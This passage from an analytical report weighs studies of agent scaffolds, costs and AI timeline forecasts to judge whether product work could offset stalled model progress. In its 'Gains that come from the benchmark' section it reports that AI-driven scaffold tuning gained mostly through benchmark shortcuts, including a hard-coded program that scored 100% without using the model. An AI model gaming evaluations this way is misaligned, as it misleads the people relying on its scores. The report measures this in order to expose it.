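The gap between the best and worst scaffolds overstates how much a product developer could improve a model's results, because few developers start with the worst. But in the test by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks, which left little room for any scaffold to help. Inkling, the weakest model tested, solved between 21 and 32 of the 51 hardest tasks, depending on the scaffold.

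Small experiments can also miss real gains. If two scaffolds gave different results on 15% of tasks, an experiment would need about 470 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. With 50 tasks, the difference would have to be about 15 points for the same chance of detection. Vats and Golev's results therefore don't rule out a useful gain.

### Thirty-five releases of one product

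These experiments compare different scaffolds at one point in time, but the productisation claim is that a product would keep improving. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. It ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The success rate did not rise significantly across the releases, and some early versions did better than later ones. Later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with many new features tended to have higher success rates but also cost more to run. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that changes to how the software managed context or communicated with the model were most likely to make results worse. Every harmful change they documented had passed the project's automated checks, because those checks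 did not measure how well the agent worked.

A steady improvement over 35 releases would be easier to detect than a difference between two scaffolds, so this null result is stronger evidence than the small number of tasks suggests. But the developers were adding features for many users and newer models, not trying to get the most out of one fixed model. Some of those features may have been useless for repairing faults. A team that knew no better model was coming would probably choose different changes and test them more carefully.

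### How scaffold gains compare with a new model

New models have usually brought larger gains than better scaffolds have. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that mini-SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. Anthropic released those models nine months apart, so the score rose by about 2.7 points a month. At that pace, a scaffold that added 5–10 points would match two to four months of model progress. The contrast is larger in METR's results. Opus 4.5 came out less than four months after GPT-5 and had more than twice its time horizon on METR's original tasks, while changing the scaffold made no clear difference to either model's time horizon.

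Public leaderboards cover many more combinations of models and scaffolds, and *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses them to estimate how much each contributes to differences in ability. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of 111 models had appeared in only one scaffold, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. Bulut therefore also analysed a smaller group in which every model had run in several scaffolds and every scaffold with several models. In that group, models accounted for 81% of the variation, scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work done by typing commands, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

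Bulut's variance estimates for Terminal-Bench can be converted into changes in success rate. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise that to about 62%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%. These results are observational, and teams choose their models and scaffolds together, so a good engineering team may choose both well.

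They also explain why Zhang and colleagues could reach the opposite conclusion. Scaffolds matter more than models when the models are about equally good, as they often are when a customer chooses between current products. Models differ much more over several years, and those larger differences are the relevant ones for judging how well products could replace frontier progress.

The gain from a complex scaffold often shrinks as models improve. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that OpenHands, a full-featured scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. On larger and more open-ended programming work, however, only the stronger models could make good use of a complex scaffold. In their own test on writing whole programs, a scaffold with better tools and specialised helper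 agents added 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some features, including general-purpose helper agents and compression of the model's context, reduced performance.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on two years of tests of frontier models. It describes scaffolding as still a key factor in advancing the frontier, according to a summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The gains on any one benchmark may still be small, since a few points can decide which system is the best in the world. The finding does not show that scaffolds could keep advancing the frontier after models stopped improving.

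Evidence from other kinds of work is thinner. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested simulated customer service for a shop on only 15 tasks. GPT-4o scored between 40% and 67% depending on the scaffold, but the plain tool-calling scaffold gave the highest score for all three models tested. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised its own scaffold for legal work. Its accuracy on ten difficult tasks rose from 45.3% to 55.8%, though it kept whichever version had scored best so far, which favours lucky runs.

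### Gains that come from the benchmark

AI agents can now improve scaffolds automatically. One agent reads the records of failed attempts, edits the scaffold, and keeps the changes that raise the score. If this worked well, product development could continue cheaply even while models stopped improving.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where such gains come from in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. They compared each improved scaffold with the original given the same amount of compute, to measure how much of the gain came from extra compute alone. They also removed shortcuts that exploited quirks of the benchmark and measured how far the score fell. Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method, 21 had significant gains. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain and extra compute 14%, so at most about a third could be a real improvement in how the system works.

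One scaffold reached a 100% success rate on simulated household tasks without using its model. The agent improving the scaffold had written a 503-line program that listed where objects usually are and set out fixed steps for heating, cooling and cleaning them. Someone who saw only the score would have thought the tiny model planned perfectly.

Results were better on SWE-bench Verified, where one 30-billion-parameter model gained 33 points. Ding and colleagues could not attribute 94% of that gain to shortcuts or extra compute. But two other models improved on the tasks used for tuning and did worse than before on new ones. Claude Opus 4.8, by far the strongest model in the study, gained nothing on this benchmark.

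*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a much larger gain for a weaker model. Stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, raising its average accuracy on four benchmarks by 27.5 points from 48.8%. With the best scaffold, it scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 did without one. The stronger models had not seen the test questions, but questions from the same benchmark can share quirks, and on one of the four benchmarks a shortcut worked consistently enough to give nearly perfect scores.

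Even if the whole gain is real, it mostly shows how a cheap model can catch up with an expensive one. If frontier progress stalled, the best model could still write scaffolds for weaker models, but there would be no stronger model to write one for it.

### More running time and more agents

A fixed model can also do more if it runs for longer or makes more attempts. In an older result that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, a small version of the programming system AlphaCode generated a million possible solutions to each problem. It beat a version that was trained with about 100 times as much compute but generated only a thousand solutions. The extra attempts helped partly because each problem came with example tests, which let the system discard most of the wrong answers.

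For current agents, the returns seem to flatten much sooner. When METR raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gave three models between 20 and 80 minutes to look for faults in software and found that more time helped only up to a point, although 40 tasks were too few for a firm result. In Dan and colleagues' experiments, the median failed attempt used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one. Agents that failed had usually kept working, so a higher limit would probably not have helped many of them succeed.

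*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gave agents up to 24 hours to build machine-learning systems for past competitions and measured how often the result would have won a medal. Letting a model read files and run its own code, instead of only writing a script in a chat window, brought by far the largest gain. After that, no extra layer of software produced a significant improvement. Results improved quickly in the first few hours and mostly levelled off after five to ten, with occasional later jumps.

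They also tested teams of agents on 14 competitions, using GLM 5.2 throughout.

| Arrangement | Medal rate for the result the system chose | Medal rate if it had always chosen its best result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent that can delegate to others | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three agents working separately | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that can message each other | 33.3% | 53.0% |

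Three agents did no better than one, and three that exchanged messages did clearly worse. All three shared one machine with a single graphics processor, so the experiment tested whether dividing a fixed amount of computing power among several agents helps, not whether tripling it would. The teams that exchanged messages also lost a lot by choosing the wrong result to submit, which a better way of judging results could partly fix.

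### Running costs and falling prices

Better scaffolds may do more to reduce costs than to raise success rates. Vats and Golev found that with Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose scaffold used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million. Goose solved 48% of the tasks and OpenCode solved 50%. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a solved task would cost about 3 cents with Goose and $1.15 with OpenCode. The real difference in cost may be smaller, because OpenCode's total includes repeated text, which AI companies often charge less for.

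A different scaffold can reduce the number of tokens a model uses, but not every model benefits this way. In tests by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, and its success rates in the two differed by 1.5 points. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million tokens per solved task in every scaffold.

The simplest design is not always the cheapest. The single long-running agent that Brilliantov and colleagues favoured had to send its whole history back to the model at every turn, so it cost about $12 per run in model use, compared with about $2 for a system that regularly started fresh sessions. Both figures were below the $24–85 it would cost to rent the graphics processor for 24 hours. Bulut puts the cost of running an agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at hundreds of dollars, or very roughly a dollar per task.

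Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. But this estimate tracks the cheapest model that can reach the score, so it includes the benefit of training new models. A fixed model becomes cheaper to run only through better chips and more efficient software. If chips kept improving by a factor of 1.3 a year and the software did not improve, the cost would fall about 2.5-fold by mid-2030.

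If frontier progress stalled, companies could still train smaller models to match the best existing one, so prices could fall further. Davidson and colleagues report in their survey that a small model called Orca roughly matched ChatGPT after learning from larger models' answers, with about a tenth of the training compute. This method cannot improve the best model, but it could make that model's abilities affordable for many more uses.

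### How training contributes to product gains

A product can seem to improve a model when the improvement came from training. Companies now train models to use tools, sometimes including the particular tools in their own products. If a company releases a new version of its coding agent with a model trained for it, customers cannot tell how much each contributed. Testing the same fixed model with two scaffolds, the software around the model, doesn't remove this problem, because the model may have been trained with only one of them.

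*Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) compared Refact-92B, a coding model whose training examples all came from OpenCode, with a baseline model of the same size in four scaffolds. Refact-92B did better in all four, so it had learned something more general than how to operate OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, the largest gain was in Claude Code, where Refact-92B scored 44.7% and the baseline 38.2%. This makes it less likely that familiarity alone explains why a company's model does well in the company's own product, though one model is not enough to rule it out.

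Training also changes how much a model gains from a given piece of software. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the final DeepSeek V4 models gained more from being able to run code than the preview versions did, apparently because they had learned to use the same software better. Someone who tested only the final models would credit the whole gain to the software.

Training makes some scaffolds unnecessary. No elaborate scaffold did significantly better than the simple agent with the leading models in the study. One appeared to do better with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, though the difference was uncertain. Brilliantov and colleagues think that training for agent work now provides much of what those scaffolds once did. If so, today's scaffold gains are small because models have learned to do much of the planning, checking and retrying themselves, not because those steps are useless.

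OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard it can be to separate a model's contribution from that of the software around it. The proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, which is about 100 years of work for one agent. No single agent could have done that much in four days, so the system around the model clearly mattered. But the agents also had to produce useful mathematics and build on one another's results, and 10,000 agents running an older model might have produced only mistakes.

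To separate these effects, OpenAI could give an older model the same 10,000-agent system and run the newer model as a single agent for much longer. If only the newer model in the full system succeeded, both the model and the system would have been necessary, and no percentage split of the credit would be meaningful. Tristan Buckmaster, who is in a dispute with OpenAI, says it took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which further complicates the question of credit. The proof is also an unusually favourable case for running many agents, because a computer could check it.

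### How much a frozen model could gain

On programming tasks with automatic checks, a leading model that already has a competent scaffold would probably gain 0 to 10 percentage points from a better one. In a rough calculation using Bulut's figures and the success curve that fits GPT-5's time horizons, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would multiply the time horizon by about 1.8. That equals three months of progress at the recent pace, or six months at the earlier pace, when the time horizon doubled every seven months.

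The gain from better software would last if models stopped improving, but there is little evidence that developers could repeat it year after year. Performance showed no upward trend across 35 releases of Qwen Code, and automatically improving scaffolds did not raise Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Verified. Several years of product work on a fixed model would probably replace only a small part of the progress that new models have brought on such tasks.

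Gains in workplaces could be much larger, because benchmarks leave out most integration work. Every scaffold in a benchmark starts with the files and permissions its task requires, which the plumbing firm's agent has to get first. Letting models run their own code produced a large gain, which suggests that access can matter more than clever scaffolding. Nobody has measured how much a frozen model gains from this kind of access across many firms.

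An experiment could settle much of the question. The organisers would choose a strong open-weight model, so that no company could change it, and pay several product teams to improve the software around it for two years. Every six months, they would test four systems on new tasks:

- the frozen model in its original scaffold
- the frozen model in its original scaffold, with as much compute as the improved product uses
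- the frozen model in the improved product
- the newest frontier model in the original scaffold

Comparing the second and third systems would show what the product work added beyond extra computation, and the fourth would show what new training had added over the same period. Each round would need at least about 500 tasks to detect a gain of five points. Some tasks should be open-ended and judged by experts who don't know which system produced the results, and some should be done in real firms, where the teams could connect the product to private records. The organisers would also record the cost of each task and the time people spent checking it. Repeating the experiment with an older model that had little training as an agent would show how much of the product gain depends on that training.

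The second year's results would matter most. If the improved product did better only in the first two rounds, productisation would extend progress only briefly after a stall. If it kept improving on new tasks through the fourth round, the gains that the Government Office for Science claims for productisation would be lasting.

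## How reliable the forecasts are

Nobody has run an experiment like that, so expectations for 2030 depend mostly on forecasts. Some forecasters extend past trends, build mathematical models or write scenarios. Research groups survey AI experts and superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Their predicted dates for the most advanced AI differ by more than 20 years.

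### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey the Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public makes new forecasts every month. The table compares the results with the forecast Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published on 10 November, and with the probabilities the appliedAI Institute last updated on 6 August.

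| Who | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
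| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| appliedAI Institute | Over 36 months, AI improves only marginally | 5% |
| appliedAI Institute | Over 36 months, AI improves at about the recent pace | 50% |
| appliedAI Institute | Over 36 months, AI improves faster and faster | 45% |

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

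The medians of 2050 and 2047 apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. On the same condition, the experts' median answers also put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that condition, a person who held all the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it would not pass 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel was also predicting its own future opinion, since the event happens when most panellists agree that AGI exists. If they are slow to agree, the date of the event will be later than the arrival of the technology. Questions of this type are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its earlier report on the panel, after readers found an error involving one of these questions.

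The appliedAI Institute's 5% estimate is the chance of something close to a stall. Its three options don't include a separate one for a moderate slowdown, such as AI improving at half the recent pace. The 36-month forecast period also ends in 2029, so the estimate is of little use for judging the slowdowns after 2028 in the UK scenarios.

### Different questions and real disagreement

People who give a date for advanced AI may mean very different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including when an AI system gains particular abilities, when it affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change the outcome.

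Even forecasts about software can differ enormously because they cover different tasks. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was 24 hours by the end of the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the same date, but only for programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, so the two forecasts could both be right.

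Differences in wording explain less of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. Replacing AI researchers is a much narrower achievement than beating professionals in every office job, but Lifland and colleagues expect little time to pass between the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a long delay between success in software and success everywhere else. Their median date for an AI system that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2030, 20 years before their median for AGI.

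The main disagreement is therefore about whether AI that can do AI research would quickly learn to do other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic does not bear on this. In the AI Futures Project's model, the later steps are also AI research, so automated researchers would speed them up. People who expect a longer wait think developers will need data from other fields, which will take time to collect however fast the research goes. AI's weak results on open-ended work make that view reasonable.

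The forecasts also rest on different assumptions and evidence. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, so a government-ordered pause would not prove them wrong. The panel answered before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and METR's November assessment, and some of its members would probably give earlier dates now. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who was sceptical in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Even with the November evidence, Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

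Some of the spread would remain even if everyone answered the same question on the same day. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, and a single median date doesn't show either.

### Panels have underestimated test scores

The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known.

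Four of the forecasts concerned AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. The largest miss was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening. But the same improvements in language models raised every score, so the results were not independent, and the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

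Later panels made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but that was only five of 15 problems. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, so ability rose less than the score did.

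The experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, about a year after the forecast. This does not prove the experts wrong, since they thought it would probably happen by 2040, but they had left a 40% chance that it would take longer.

Progress is also outpacing the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of time horizons. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. By November, the longest horizon was probably around four to seven hours. Another doubling or so would bring it to eight hours by spring 2027. The median superforecaster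 expected eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

Superforecasters were further off than experts on the 2022 benchmarks but gave the earlier date for eight-hour tasks, so neither group is clearly better at forecasting AI. Across all 38 questions in the tournament, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. But neither individuals nor the medians beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

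Extrapolating trends worked well partly because many of the 38 questions were about things that change slowly. Trends are good evidence about next year's score on a test where scores are already rising, but weaker evidence about 2030, because a small error in the growth rate compounds. They also cannot show whether success on tests will carry over to ordinary work.

### One-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely

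A different group made much more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had worked in AI or studied it. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real code) | 88% | 80.9% |
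| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These people expected fast progress and were roughly right, which counts in their favour. But forecasting 2025 well does not show that someone is right about 2030. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views on long-term risks.

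Cotra came third out of the 421, but her 2026 forecast shows how hard it has become to predict even one year ahead. On 14 January, the best measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, and on 5 March she guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

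METR's November result of about 40 hours is at the top of her January range and less than half her revised guess. She was right in March that 24 hours looked too low, but she may have corrected too far. Human working times are uncertain enough that the true figure could still be her original median, so even a forecast with an exact number can be hard to grade.

### How modelled timelines work and why they move

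The AI Futures Project uses a mathematical model to forecast AI milestones from measurements of today's AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain a simplified version that forecasts when coding will be fully automated. They define full automation as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

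The calculation starts from how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. If AI makes engineers twice as fast, the speed-up is 2 and the gain over working without AI is 1. The simplified model assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of about 20. The number of months remaining is then

D × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1))

where u is the present speed-up and D is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were 2 and five months. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

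| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower limit | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2, his median | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | 5 months | September 2027 |

A disagreement about how useful AI is today can therefore move the date by more than two and a half years. The AI Futures Project also estimated the date from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar answers, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for each method himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent teams would be.

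Tadepalli is especially doubtful about speed-ups that staff report for themselves. He calculates that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models, and he doubts that the researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, though that is relative to GPT-5.2 rather than to no AI.

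The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, he and all his co-authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

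Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also revised its forecast, lowering the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Revising forecasts as new evidence arrives is good practice, but a median can move by a year or more within months, so it is risky to plan as if the latest one were settled.

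Modelled timelines are most useful for showing which measurements matter. Better data on how much AI speeds up research would narrow the range of forecast dates more than another survey of opinions would. The timeline models provide much less evidence about work outside AI companies, because few of their inputs come from there.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. The team chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, but their medians were later. The most likely year can come well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Many readers took the title as the date the team expected. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, according to *Introducing AI 2027*.

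In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with their scenario's numerical predictions. In February, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Coding agents were about as useful and as unreliable as the scenario had described, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. By mid-2026, contrary to the scenario, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, and surveys showed much less public concern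 about AI than predicted.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which prediction one uses, because the forecasters published a graph containing an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. Anyone who saw the graph would reasonably say that progress was a third slower than predicted.

In August, one of the worst grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which was well behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the reversal may reflect real progress, but METR's evidence was also new, and Tadepalli thinks much of the speedup came from extra computing power. Because the authors graded their own work, the safest conclusion is that progress in most areas was somewhat slower than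 in the scenario, which was still much closer to events than most expert forecasts from the same period.

### What the UK's 2023 scenarios got right and wrong

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is the first edition of the scenarios, which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. As with the 2026 edition, GO-Science did not present them as predictions, so no single scenario can be right or wrong. The set as a whole can still be checked, because it fails as a planning tool if events fall outside its range.

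One scenario, AI Disappoints, was at the low end of the 2023 capability scale, where AI in 2030 would improve only gradually and would still be limited to "call and response" under human oversight. Models that run engineering projects for days had already passed that level by 2026, more than three years before 2030. Investors may still lose interest in AI before 2030, as they do in the scenario, but its description of the technology is out of date. The Office replaced it in the new edition.

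At the high end, AI could improve itself, set its own goals and act without human input, including in the physical world. Nothing has ruled that out for 2030. But a single scale described AI's development poorly, because by 2026 agents were highly autonomous in software but still struggled with open-ended work. The 2026 edition describes this unevenness much better.

The Office did better on the background trends it considered fairly certain in every scenario. It said frontier models would keep improving for the next few years, and a few companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, would remain at or near the frontier. It reported that experts did not expect shortages of data or computing power to be an immediate problem. All of this has held up. These were cautious claims, mostly that existing trends would continue, but in 2023 many people would have disputed that models would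 keep improving.

The 2023 edition therefore gives some support to the 2026 decision to let capability rise in every scenario. It also shows that a range that looks wide when published can soon prove too narrow. The slow scenarios of 2026 may become outdated as quickly as the OECD's figures for a stall did.

### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasts about AI have been too optimistic. In April 2019, Elon Musk said he expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Musk more recently predicted AGI by the end of 2026, according to *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum. With less than four weeks left in the year, the best models still fail more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

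Experts have also overestimated how much AI would help people at work. Before METR published its trial of experienced programmers in early 2025, it asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the result. They expected AI to cut task times by 38–39%, but the programmers took 19% longer with it.

Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. They underestimated progress in software that companies could improve by training larger models, but overestimated progress in equipment that somebody had to build and pay for.

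Forecasters have more often underestimated AI test scores and overestimated changes that depend on equipment, institutions or daily work. AI companies' revenue is an important exception, since even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it by almost half. These examples are not a random sample of forecasts, but they give more reason to trust the UK finding about what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 than to expect equally large benefits by then.

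### The missing forecast about better products

Almost no forecast covers the second half of the UK finding, the gains from better products if frontier progress slows. The appliedAI Institute says a plateau in capability would not mean a plateau in impact, but it does not estimate the gains. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project asks for predictions of benchmark scores, revenue, research speed-ups and public opinion. New models and better products could both affect the first three, so the predictions cannot separate their effects.

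Researchers already know how to ask about hypothetical situations. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect if AI research sped up by various amounts. A similar survey could ask about a slowdown. A suitable question might be:

> Take the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 1 January 2027. In January 2030, by how many percentage points will the best product built on that model beat the same model in its original scaffold, on 1,000 new professional tasks with the same computing power per task?

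Programs would check half of the tasks, and experts who did not know which system had done the work would judge the other half. Forecasters would give a median and an 80% range for each half. Product developers could add any software, tools or records. They could also fine-tune the model for one occupation at a time, using up to 1% of the computing power of its original training. This limit would keep most new frontier training out of the result.

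Each forecaster would give two answers, one that applies whatever happens and one that applies only if progress slows sharply. A slowdown could mean that the best score on the index rises by less than five points a year from 2027 to 2029. The AI Futures Project put the pace at about 15 points a year in August 2026. If progress did not slow, the organisers could not grade the second answer, but they could still grade the first because the model itself would not have changed.

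Developers usually abandon an old model when a better one comes out, so the organisers would have to pay several teams to keep working on the old one. Even then, the measured gain might be smaller than in a real slowdown, when companies could move many more engineers and chips to product work. The difference between a forecaster's two answers would show how much extra gain they expect from that shift.

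The scaffold experiments suggest a median of perhaps five points for the tasks that programs check. They offer little guidance on the other half of the tasks, where access to a firm's records and knowledge of its customers could matter much more than the scaffold.
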